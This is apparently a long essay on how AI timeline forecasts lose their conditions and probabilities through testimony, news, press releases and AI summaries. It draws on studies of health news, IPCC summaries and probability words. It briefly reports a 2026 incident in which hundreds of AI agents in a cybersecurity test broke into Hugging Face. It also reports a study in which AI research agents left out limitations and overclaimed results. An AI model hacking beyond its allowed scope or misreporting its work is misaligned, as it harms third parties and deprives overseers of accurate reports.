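Ben Buchanan, the top AI adviser in the Biden White House, was less certain about AGI than the title of his interview with the journalist Ezra Klein suggests, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (Klein, 2025). Buchanan said he expected extraordinarily capable systems within a couple of years, "quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency", and thought the term AGI would fit them, though he disliked it. When Klein asked what the term meant, Buchanan gave the usual definition, a system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can. He said he didn't know that "we'll quite see that in the next four years or so", but he expected something like it.

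So a listener could come away with either answer, and the confusion began with Buchanan. The title made it worse by presenting one former official's hedged view as something "the government" knew.

Buchanan said that in the White House he had seen "trend lines that looked very clear", and that the administration had tried to prepare the country for where they led. He mentioned a national security memorandum of October 2024, an offer to help AI companies protect their systems from spies, and a government competition to test AI on cyber defence. This is better evidence of uptake than Vance's remark, because an official who took part in the decisions named both the expectation and the policies. But he was speaking after leaving office, and people tend to remember their reasons as tidier than they were. Several of the policies also made sense without AGI. For instance, he said the government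 already collects more satellite images than its staff can look at.

Buchanan's account depends most on a forecast when he discusses competition with China. He argued that the United States had to keep its lead because of the economic, military and intelligence advantages that AGI or something like it would bring. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, had taken this reasoning much further in its November 2024 annual report. Its leading recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, with long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies and top priority for defence supplies.

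The commission defined AGI as systems that are as good as or better than people in all cognitive domains and that surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A machine could meet the first standard years before the second. The recommendation gave no date or probability for either. This omission is more serious than the one in von der Leyen's speech, because the case for a crash programme depends on timing. If AGI is five years away, contracts signed now might decide who builds it first, but if it is forty years away, they will mostly pay for computers that are obsolete long before then.

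The commission's case was mainly about China. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the report offered little evidence of such a race, as distinct from heavy Chinese investment in AI. Congress was free to ignore the recommendation, but it shows that an official body was willing to base a very expensive proposal on an unstated forecast.

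### Kokotajlo's testimony to the Senate

Kokotajlo testified on 30 September 2026 to a subcommittee of the Senate's homeland security committee. The hearing was about an incident in July, when AI agents made by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code and models. He submitted a long written statement and spoke for five minutes. He published the text of the talk as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026).

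He gave senators a surprising amount of his forecast, including the milestone, the probability, the date and the fact that the estimate was his own. He described the milestone in ordinary words, as AI companies automating "the whole research process, not just the coding". He said it was unclear when they would succeed, but that his team thought it could happen "any year now", and added, "I personally would guess about 50% chance by end of 2028". That matches the forecast he had published in August, which gave an even chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

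The main assumption lost in Kokotajlo's talk was that development would go as fast as is technically feasible. The AI Futures Project had been making its dates conditional on this since August, but he didn't say so. His recommendations strongly hinted at it. He said that OpenAI and Anthropic used around half of their computing power for AI research and development, and that cutting this to 10%, for example, would significantly slow the race to automate research. Anyone who followed that argument would understand that Congress could change the date, but couldn't tell whether the 50% probability already allowed for the chance that it would.

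He was more careful to present the consequences as conditional. If companies automate AI research, he said, they will command swarms of agents hundreds of times larger than the swarm of roughly one thousand that attacked Hugging Face, and will rely on AI-written explanations of what is happening. He called this "a recipe for disaster" but gave no probability in the talk. In an interview reported by Sözcü, he put the chance of a catastrophe such as human extinction at about 70% on the present course.

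*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) quoted Kokotajlo's phrase about putting "AIs in charge of making the AIs that make the AIs" but left out his 50% estimate. It did include a forecast from another witness, Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation group Apollo Research, that the leading companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. The two witnesses were talking about nearly the same event and nearly the same date, but readers got only the forecast worded with "could", which is compatible with almost any probability.

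The senators mostly discussed other things. Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman, wanted companies to pay for the damage their agents cause. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that most of the other Republicans on the panel emphasized competition with China, while Democrats asked for mandatory safety standards. Joni Ernst, a Republican, argued against a pause on much the same grounds as Vance, that China would not pause either. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted this and asked why a government that tightly controls its internet would let AI agents operate uncontrolled.

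The testimony probably did not produce Hawley's bill, because he had announced it the day before. He also said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he wanted to talk about accountability "rather than all of this talk about the end of the world". A liability rule suits that view because it applies to damage whenever it happens, so Congress can pass one without accepting any timeline.

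The July incident, far more than any forecast, led to the hearing. Chris Painter of METR told the senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test, and that around 700 had ended up taking part in the attack. Liu describes this as the main example of why lawmakers no longer consider the problem hypothetical. They learned from the forecasts that such incidents might get worse. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

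Hawley's earlier decision to investigate OpenAI is harder to interpret. The Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* says he acted in light of concerns that had peaked that week, when a former Anthropic researcher said AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". That warning gives a date but no probability. It may have affected when Hawley acted, but he was investigating a hack that had already happened.

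Another bill discussed at the hearing comes closer to addressing the uncertainty in forecasts. The bill, from Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems and assess the risk of events such as loss of control. The government would then have its own evidence and rely less on witnesses' estimates. Legislators could support the bill just as easily whether they put the chance of loss of control at 5% or 50%.

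### Warnings used to argue for a ban

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, has used scientists' warnings to support much stronger measures. He planned a private briefing for senators on 16 September 2026 with the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and METR's Ajeya Cotra (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). That month, he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist.

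In November, Hinton warned that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. This deadline presumably depends on a forecast of AI progress, but the quoted phrase doesn't include what he expects to happen in a year or how likely it is. Common Dreams reported the warning in an article about a similar one from Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang. Representative Yassamin Ansari responded that action "can't wait until 2027" and called for a pause and a ban. The article thus moves from an uncertain deadline to a fixed one within a few paragraphs, though Ansari may have been thinking of Wang's remark that the next year would be decisive.

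Sanders put it more cautiously. If some of the world's leading scientists are concerned about losing control of AI, he asked, "shouldn't we do everything in our power to prevent it?" He gave no date or percentage. Common Dreams added Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. Sanders's argument does not require a timeline, but it does require accepting that a small chance of catastrophe justifies a costly ban, which his opponents dispute. He had introduced the bill in September, so the November warnings could have helped him justify it but could not have prompted it.

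Legislators sometimes ask for risk estimates they haven't been given. At a New York City Council hearing described in Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*, the council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked AI companies to quantify the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know, and that it did not matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because no such level was "remotely acceptable". But the size of the risk matters a great deal to a council deciding how much to restrict the technology. And if even a 1% chance is unacceptable, a company that can't rule it out needs to explain why it is still building the technology.

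Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, did answer in terms of probability at the same hearing. He thought it "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control to AI, and he included the condition "on the current path". The council was considering bills to protect whistleblowers and create a city-run "kill switch", which it had introduced without an agreed estimate of the risk.

### Official reports with several futures

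Von der Leyen's speech offered only one scenario, though the Commission's spokesperson later said that responsible planning means preparing for different scenarios. Several official bodies have published sets of scenarios.

The UK Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for 2030 as background for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It built them from five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. In one scenario a highly capable AI is on the verge of escaping human control, and in another AI disappoints its users and investors. The scenarios therefore include slow adoption, a possibility that many timelines leave out.

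The OECD's 2026 paper on AI trajectories to 2030 describes four futures, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, treats a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration as plausible by 2030, and gives reasons for each. For example, shortages of data or energy could slow progress, while AI that speeds up AI research could accelerate it.

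An earlier edition of Bengio's report, published in January 2025, four months before the budget speech, said that experts disagreed about whether capabilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. The EU had a representative on the report's advisory panel. That disagreement would have suited von der Leyen's argument better than a date, since she was asking for money that could be moved when events didn't go to plan.

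In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND asked senators what the government would do if, in the next few years, a leading AI company announced a model with extraordinary abilities. Senators could discuss the question without agreeing on how likely the announcement was. The Washington Times (2025) quoted the testimony's invitation to "consider an AGI" that breaks out onto the internet, but this hypothetical case began to sound like an expectation when the paper added that RAND was "far from the only one worried about rogue AI".

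Scenarios also have a drawback, because most of these reports do not say how likely each one is. Ministers can cite the scenario where progress accelerates to justify investing in AI, or the one where it stalls to justify saving the money. Kokotajlo's estimate of a 50% chance by the end of 2028 is more useful for choosing between them, but it went out of date quickly. By November his team expected the same milestone in 2027, while the Senate's record still had his September figure.

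## Counts of what news reports, press releases and AI summaries leave out

To measure how often caveats disappear, researchers have to collect many texts and apply the same written rules to all of them. They have done this most for health news, where a paper often reaches journalists through a press release, much as a forecast reaches them through a summary.

### Health research and its press releases

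*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compares 462 press releases about health studies with the original papers and with 668 news stories. Twenty leading British universities issued the releases in 2011.

For studies that had found only a correlation, coders rated each text's main claim on a seven-step scale. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" is near the bottom, "might increase" is higher, and "increases" is at the top. A press release or news story counted as exaggerated if its claim was stronger than any in the paper. Coders also looked for advice that went further than the paper's, and for claims about people based on animal or cell studies. Exaggeration already in the paper did not count, so the results probably understate the problem.

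| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated, if the release did | News that exaggerated, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal or cell results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Among news stories about correlational studies, 92 followed an exaggerated press release and 169 followed one without exaggeration. Of these, 81% of the first group (about 75 stories) and 18% of the second (about 30) were exaggerated. Roughly seven in ten exaggerated stories therefore came from a release that had already exaggerated, and journalists introduced the exaggeration in the rest. The November 2026 forecast followed the majority pattern, because its title had dropped the condition about a slowdown before any journalist wrote about it.

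In *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study with 348 releases from 2014 and 2015. The results were almost the same for causal claims (82% against 16%) and similar for animal studies, but the link for advice disappeared. The advice category was a poor measure of distortion from the start, because the coding rules counted any advice missing from the paper as exaggeration, even sensible advice such as not eating too much chocolate.

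### Caveats in press releases

Press officers may leave caveats out because they expect journalists to cut them, or to ignore stories that include them. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, checked both fears by adding 534 releases from scientific journals to their earlier sample. Only 14% of the releases about correlational research warned against inferring a cause. Including this caveat seemed to help a great deal: it appeared in 46% of the news stories when the release contained it, compared with 10% when the release did not. Releases with the caveat also got news coverage slightly more often (63% against 47%).

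Careful press offices might differ from others in many ways, so these figures can't show that the caveats caused the difference. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, therefore ran a randomised trial with nine British press offices. They suggested changes to 312 press releases before publication, randomly assigning each release more accurate wording for its main claim, an explicit statement about whether the study could show a cause, both, or only a trivial change such as "drink" for "beverage". They then coded 2,257 news items.

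The trial's results were weaker than the earlier correlations. News headlines matched the strength of the evidence in 56% of cases when the researchers had tried to correct the release's claims, and in 52% when they had not. Explicit statements about cause appeared in 15% of news items when the researchers had tried to add one to the release and in 10% otherwise, a difference that could be due to chance. But press offices could reject the suggestions, and many had started adding caveats on their own, so the groups differed less than planned. Comparing releases by what they actually contained gives a much larger gap, 20% against under 1%, but that comparison is no longer randomised.

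Adams and colleagues found no sign that caution reduced coverage, but Bratton and colleagues cite a Dutch study of 129 press releases in which the exaggerated ones were about 1.5 times as likely to make the news.

This is a reason for AI forecasters to put the condition and the probability in the summary, and preferably in the title. Some journalists will probably copy them, and the forecast is likely to lose little coverage. Nobody has tested this with forecasts, though, and a condition such as "assuming no deliberate slowdown" changes what the forecast claims, while readers use a health caveat such as "this study can't prove cause" to judge how far to trust a result.

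### Climate summaries and their coverage

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, condenses its long reports into Summaries for Policymakers. Barkemeyer, Dessai and colleagues (2016), in *Linguistic analysis of IPCC summaries for policymakers and associated coverage*, ran software on 1,010 texts from 1990 to 2014, consisting of these summaries and the coverage of them in newspapers and in the journals *Nature* and *Science*. They measured how hard the texts were to read with the Flesch Reading Ease formula:

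score = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A higher score means an easier text. The IPCC summaries averaged 20 and tabloid articles averaged 50. The summary on cutting emissions in the 2014 report scored 6.7, the lowest in the sample.

The researchers sensibly recommended making the summaries more readable, but removing caveats can also raise the readability score. If an editor cuts a ten-word condition from every 30-word sentence and the average word length stays the same, the score rises by about 10 points, a third of the gap between the IPCC and the tabloids.

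Barkemeyer and colleagues also counted optimistic and pessimistic words. Newspapers, especially tabloids, were more pessimistic than the summaries, and coverage grew more pessimistic over the period. A later automated analysis, *Framing the climate crisis*, found little change in the tone of news about IPCC reports between 2013 and 2022. Neither result shows whether journalists kept the IPCC's probabilities.

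News coverage of the readability study left out a qualification. Quartz's *UN climate reports are becoming more optimistic and much harder to read* reported that the summaries were getting harder to read. Barkemeyer and colleagues had found that the first summaries were easier to read than later ones, but the differences between the five rounds of reports were not statistically significant, and they described readability as "relatively constant" in their abstract.

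Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, come closer to measuring what happens to a forecast's range. They used language models to score about 114,000 pairs of matching claims, comparing the IPCC's technical summaries with its Summaries for Policymakers, then those Summaries with articles in ten American and British outlets. At both steps, the claims shifted towards the more severe end of the evidence but stayed within the ranges that the IPCC accepts. The shift came mainly from emphasising the larger numbers in a range. Making findings sound more certain contributed less, and choosing worst-case emissions scenarios contributed almost nothing.

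If a report projects a sea-level rise of 0.3 to 1 metre, a newspaper can write "up to 1 metre" without making a factual error, but its readers will probably picture a rise close to a metre. The Turkish headline similarly gave only 2028 from a range of 2028 to 2030.

Using language models as coders makes a count this large practical, but the models may misread the claims. Pielke, in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, notes that three models from different companies all found a shift in the same direction, although one gave lower scores. This agreement makes a quirk of one model an unlikely explanation for the shift, but all three could share a bias.

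### News about AI

Studies of AI news mostly measure tone and topic. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined three leading American daily newspapers and found their coverage generally cautious, with more attention to present uses than to speculative futures. The tone was more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or sellers. *Less hype, more drama* (University of Manchester) describes similarly nuanced coverage in American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers between June 2020 and September 2023. *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (Constructive Institute, 2026) coded 498 articles by hand and rated 47% of them positive.

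None of these studies records whether an article kept a forecast's conditions, and no published count of AI news appears to do so. Tone is a poor substitute, because "AI will replace programmers by 2030" and "AI will replace programmers by 2030 if nobody slows its development" are different forecasts that would probably get the same tone rating. Researchers could measure the loss directly by adapting the method used in studies of health news and checking each article against its source for the milestone, the probability and the condition.

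The nearest equivalent for AI forecasts covers only nine Chinese-language items about *AI 2027*, mostly from the first few days after its release. The researchers who collected them described each one instead of calculating rates, and nine items would be too few for a reliable percentage. Several items described the 71-page report as 76 pages long, which suggests that their writers copied from one another.

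Chinese coverage left out different things from the Western press. An article on two mainstream platforms, Sina Finance and The Paper, reduced the scenario to a list of dated events and removed everything about China. This removed much of the explanation for the dates, because competition between the United States and China is a large part of why neither side slows down in the original. A personal blog kept the politics but gave only the ending in which the race continues, which made that outcome look inevitable. The blogger also added constraints that he thought the scenario had overlooked, including the supply of energy and data.

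The most faithful of the short retellings called *AI 2027* a science fiction article and had 24 views after about two weeks, while a discussion thread had more than 155,000. Counting every text equally would therefore give little indication of what most people saw, and view counts don't show what readers concluded. The researchers hoped that patterns of censorship might indicate how seriously the Chinese government takes AGI, but they couldn't tell whether authors, editors or officials had made the cuts. Published texts also can't show what officials did with a forecast.

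### Summaries written by AI

Language models have added a step between forecasts and their readers. A minister's adviser can ask a chatbot to summarize a long report, and a journalist can ask it to draft an article. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) reports a rise in apparently AI-written news articles since the release of ChatGPT, largest in local outlets and smallest at major ones, although the detection software also flagged some weather templates. Language models also drafted the RAND review by Sarma and colleagues, so some of what policymakers read about AI timelines is already AI-drafted.

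Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, examined 4,900 summaries by ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, LLaMA and DeepSeek. The models summarized 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, and some of them also summarized 100 full medical articles. The researchers counted a conclusion as broad if it did any of three things:

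- It made a claim about a whole category without saying how many members it applied to, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- It put a result in the present tense, so that "the treatment was safe" in one trial became "the treatment is safe".
- It recommended an action.

A summary overgeneralized if it contained a broad conclusion and the original did not. Reports of surveys can overgeneralize AI forecasts in the same way, for instance by turning the median answer of the researchers who replied into "AI researchers expect".

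Summaries from six of the ten models contained broad conclusions significantly more often than the original abstracts did. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of the summaries by ChatGPT-4o and 89 of those by LLaMA 3.3. Summaries by the Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. Most of the newer models did worse than the older ones. The measure is strict, though, and counts a change from "did not increase" to "does not increase" even when other evidence justifies it.

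Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of full articles with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarize research for other doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. According to the abstract, the models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalizations, but this is based on an odds ratio of 4.85, which is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities. If 40% of the human summaries had contained such generalizations, for example, the same odds ratio would imply about 76% for the models, less than twice as many. A university press office might have done worse than these experts, who were writing for other doctors.

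When the prompt told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion almost doubled. DeepSeek's total of broad conclusions on the medical abstracts rose from 46 to 87. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, falling from 31 to 24. The researchers don't know why the odds rose, but they guess that mentioning inaccuracy makes it more likely, just as telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one.

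Models may write overly broad summaries partly because of how they interpret text. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that two leading models interpreted unqualified statements differently from scientists, and suggests that models overgeneralize because they take such statements more broadly than their authors meant. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, in some fields, a model usually judged a paper's main result to be stronger from the abstract than from the discussion section. A chatbot that can open only the abstract is therefore working from a text that leaves out some of the paper's hedges.

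The newest models Peters and Chin-Yee tested, in March 2025, are now old. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five later models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Raters who didn't know which summaries were human ranked the human one above the model's 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. They rated the human summaries as more informative and more faithful to the source, by up to half a point on a five-point scale, but GPT's and Claude's as more coherent. So a reader who judges a summary by how well it reads may prefer the one that leaves out more.

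In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite 397 scientific findings as if for The New York Times, then had another model judge whether each rewrite sounded more or less certain than the original. The table gives their results for the most capable model tested from each of three companies.

| Model | Certainty changed | Sounded more certain | Sounded less certain |
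|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 15% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 32% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70% | 50% | 20% |

Most of the models in the study raised the certainty of findings more often than they lowered it, but GPT-5.4 lowered it more often on this task. By the same measure, human journalists changed the certainty of 24% of the findings, though they were not working to the same instructions. People often disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the differences between models.

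When scientific findings were rewritten repeatedly, most of the change came in the first rewrite. With sentences from radiology reports, which contain more hedges, Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of them sound more certain after one rewrite and 40% after five. A carefully hedged AI forecast may be more like the radiology reports, but neither group of researchers tested forecasts.

The two studies also conflict on how users should set a model's "temperature", which controls the randomness of its output. Peters and Chin-Yee recommended setting it to zero because this had reduced overgeneralization, but Belem and colleagues found that doing so increased distortion of certainty. The studies used different models and measures, which may explain the conflict, and newer models released since then could behave differently again. Belem and colleagues also found that telling the models to keep the meaning,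 add nothing unsupported and preserve the original's certainty cut the share of distorted news rewrites from 64% to 42%. With these instructions, the remaining errors were about as likely to understate certainty as to overstate it.

AI models also leave out caveats when they report their own work. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 carried out 100 research tasks, failing to state important limitations in 70 and claiming too much in 77. If forecasters let such agents write up their forecasting models, some caveats will be missing from the original report.

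## Experiments on how readers understand forecasts

To find out whether readers draw the wrong conclusion when news reports leave out caveats, researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of a message and compare their answers. Counting the missing caveats doesn't show this. Most of the experiments use messages about climate, intelligence analysis or health, so applying their results to AI forecasts takes some judgement.

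### Words for probabilities

In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet Union would attack Yugoslavia that year. Sherman Kent, who helped run the office, took this to mean about a 65% chance. Collins, in *Words of estimative probability*, recounts that Kent asked the members of the Board of National Estimates, who had agreed on the wording, for their own figures, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

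Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, argued that analysts should use a few expressions of odds consistently. His essay opens with an officer describing a newly photographed airfield. The officer states the runway's length as a fact, calls the airfield "almost certainly" military, and says it is "possible" the enemy will expand it. Listeners can attach rough odds to "almost certainly", but "possible" fits almost any probability. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, reported a survey that found general agreement on what "probable" means but much disagreement about other expressions, so choosing words carefully solves part of the problem.

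Kent's attempt to put numbers on such judgements failed at the time, but several organisations, including the IPCC, now define their probability words numerically. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the IPCC's terms as intended. They showed 13 sentences based on an IPCC report to 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois, 60% of them students, and asked what probability the authors intended in each. Some volunteers saw only the words, others could also open the IPCC's table of definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range printed beside each term.

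| Term | IPCC definition | Median answer, no numbers in the sentence | Median answer, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers, the typical reader saw no difference between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A quarter of the volunteers thought "very likely" meant a chance below 70%. Only 3% of those who saw just the words gave a range for "very likely" that was entirely above 90%, and being able to open the table raised this to 6%.

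The researchers had reworded four of the sentences to use the negative terms, which produced some awkward double negatives, such as a claim that heatwaves are very unlikely not to become more frequent. These were probably not the main reason readers did so badly with "very unlikely", because answers did not differ systematically between sentences that used the same term.

Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, repeated the experiment with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers everywhere placed the probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Most took "very likely" to mean about 70%, according to Fordham University. Readers therefore underestimate likely dangers and overestimate unlikely ones.

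### Where the numbers go

In the Illinois experiment, printing the ranges inside the sentences reduced the share of answers outside the IPCC's definitions from 53% to 41%. That is a useful gain, but many people still gave the wrong range even when the sentence included the right one. The scale may explain some of these errors. The IPCC defines "likely" as anything above 66%, which includes the range for "very likely", but a reader could reasonably assume that it stops at 90%.

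In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) used the US intelligence agencies' scale of probability terms, whose ranges do not overlap. They asked 924 members of the public, mostly Australians, what range the writers of real intelligence reports had meant by each term. They scored each answer by its overlap with the official range. If a reader says 1% to 15% and the official range is 5% to 20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, so the score is 53%.

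Readers who saw only words averaged 32%, while those who also saw numbers in brackets after each term averaged 66%. A link to the full table, or a box that appeared when the reader moved the mouse over the term, made little difference. Wintle and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which readers opened a linked table only about one time in eight. Four newspapers likewise credited Kokotajlo with Lifland's results, although the AI Futures Project's website had labelled them as Lifland's.

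Forecasters could also give a numerical range without a probability word. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, gave 1,202 Americans and Canadians an invented intelligence assessment about whether half of a group of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive. Among those who had first seen NATO's full scale, 40% gave an estimate inside the official range when the assessment used only words. The figure was 69% when the assessment gave a numerical range, with or without a word.

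In the words-only group, 37% of people answered almost exactly 50%, whether the event was described as "likely" or "unlikely". Fewer than 10% did when the sentence included numbers. Some of these answers may have come from the word "half" in the assessment, but people also tend to say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they don't know. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance by 2030 might therefore sound as if they have no idea, even though the figure is a strong claim.

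Official scales also define the same terms differently. The IPCC uses "very unlikely" for a chance of under 10%, while the US intelligence agencies use it for 5% to 20%. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares the IPCC's scale, on which "likely" runs to 100%, with those of NATO and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), on which it stops at 90%. An official who has learned one scale can therefore misread a report that uses another. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that research on communicating uncertainty consistently criticises the use of words alone.

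A vague milestone makes the problem worse. In the Illinois experiment, readers assigned a higher probability to "likely" in a sentence about "the most extreme" hot and cold nights than in one about a sea-level rise of 4 metres. Budescu and colleagues suspected that the looser definition of the event caused the difference, though the events differed in other ways too. "AGI is likely by 2030" specifies neither the event nor its probability precisely, so two people can agree with the sentence and expect very different things.

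### Detailed stories

A scenario gives readers a chain of events instead of a probability. To study how people judge such chains, Tversky and Kahneman (1983, *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*) questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

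These answers break a basic rule of probability:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Every future that contains both an invasion and a suspension contains a suspension, so the two events together can't be more likely than the suspension by itself. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Long scenarios give it plenty of room. Suppose a story has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is

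0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17,

or 17%. A reader who finds each step plausible will probably find the story plausible too, although it is about five to one against.

One objection is that people might take "a suspension" to mean a suspension without an invasion. *Conjunction Fallacy*, a forum post about the experiment, answers that each group saw only one statement, so the analysts had no reason to read it as excluding the other. A better defence of the analysts is that the invasion gave the second group a cause that the first group hadn't thought of. In that case the second group responded sensibly to a new idea, and the first group's mistake was failing to imagine it. A good scenario can likewise show readers how something they had dismissed might happen. It should then raise their estimate of the outcome, however it comes about, to at least their estimate of the story.

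Scenario writers can also say that the story illustrates a range of futures and that they don't expect it to come true in detail. The arithmetic supports them. Suppose the final event of the five-step story also happens in 30% of the futures that depart from the story at some point. Its total probability is then

17% + 83% × 30% ≈ 42%.

So the ending of a scenario such as *AI 2027* can be fairly likely even if the story is not. But the defence works only if readers treat the details as examples, and the Istanbul result suggests that even professionals may treat them as evidence.

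The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that many such errors disappear when people think about frequencies instead of the probability of a single event, as Collins describes in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Forecasters who run a simulation many times could easily report frequencies. For example, they could write, "The story's ending occurred in 42 of 100 runs, and in 17 of those 42 it came about in this way," which makes it obvious that the second group is part of the first.

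### Ranges

Replacing a single date with a range restores some of the uncertainty, but readers can misunderstand the range. For example, if a weather forecast gives a range of 18 to 24 degrees for tomorrow's high, a reader could mistake 18 degrees for the night-time low. The reader would then think the range shows how much the temperature will change, rather than how uncertain the forecaster is about the high.

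Readers can make the same mistake with AI timelines. When CBS News reported an estimate of "1 to 10 years" for superintelligence, readers could have thought that AI would begin to surpass people the next year and finish in ten, when the forecast was for a single arrival at an unknown time. A few extra words would help, such as "it will probably arrive at some point between 2027 and 2036, but we don't know when".

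People also disagree about whether giving a range is a sign of honesty and competence. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies of official estimates of environmental health risks in which 25% to 49% of participants thought it was, while 8% to 20% saw it as a sign of the opposite. It also describes small focus groups that looked at a graph of how much mammography reduces deaths from breast cancer. The uncertainty interval confused the less educated women and lowered their trust, while the more educated women generally wanted doctors to show it to patients.

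### Retelling from person to person

*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) studied what happens when people pass on a warning in conversation. The first person in each of 15 chains spent 18 minutes reading six articles about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent. That person then discussed triclosan with a second, who discussed it with a third, and so on for up to ten people. The researchers recorded the conversations and tracked 61 points of information.

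In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 points. The second person passed on 13 of them, and only three reached the end, all distorted. Participants had also added seven points, two of which survived. Most of the loss across the chains came in the first two retellings, after which each point had about a 20% chance of disappearing at each step. Even at that lower rate, a caveat would have only about a one-in-three chance of surviving five retellings (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Language models similarly changed the certainty of scientific findings most in their first rewrite.

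The experiment found no clear difference in how quickly different kinds of information disappeared. It compared categories such as side effects and personal anecdotes, not conditions and probabilities, so it can't show whether people forget conditions faster than other details. But leaving the condition out of a forecast does more damage than leaving one of several side effects out of a warning.

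Alarming statements lasted longer than reassuring ones. On the researchers' fitted curves, the number of reassuring statements had fallen to about 11% of its starting level by the tenth person, and the number of alarming ones to about 24%. People who thought the chemical was dangerous tended to drop the reassuring statements, and those who were less worried did the opposite, though the correlation was fairly weak (0.25).

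Moussaïd and colleagues summarized a listener's change of mind in an equation:

new view = old view + s × (message − old view)

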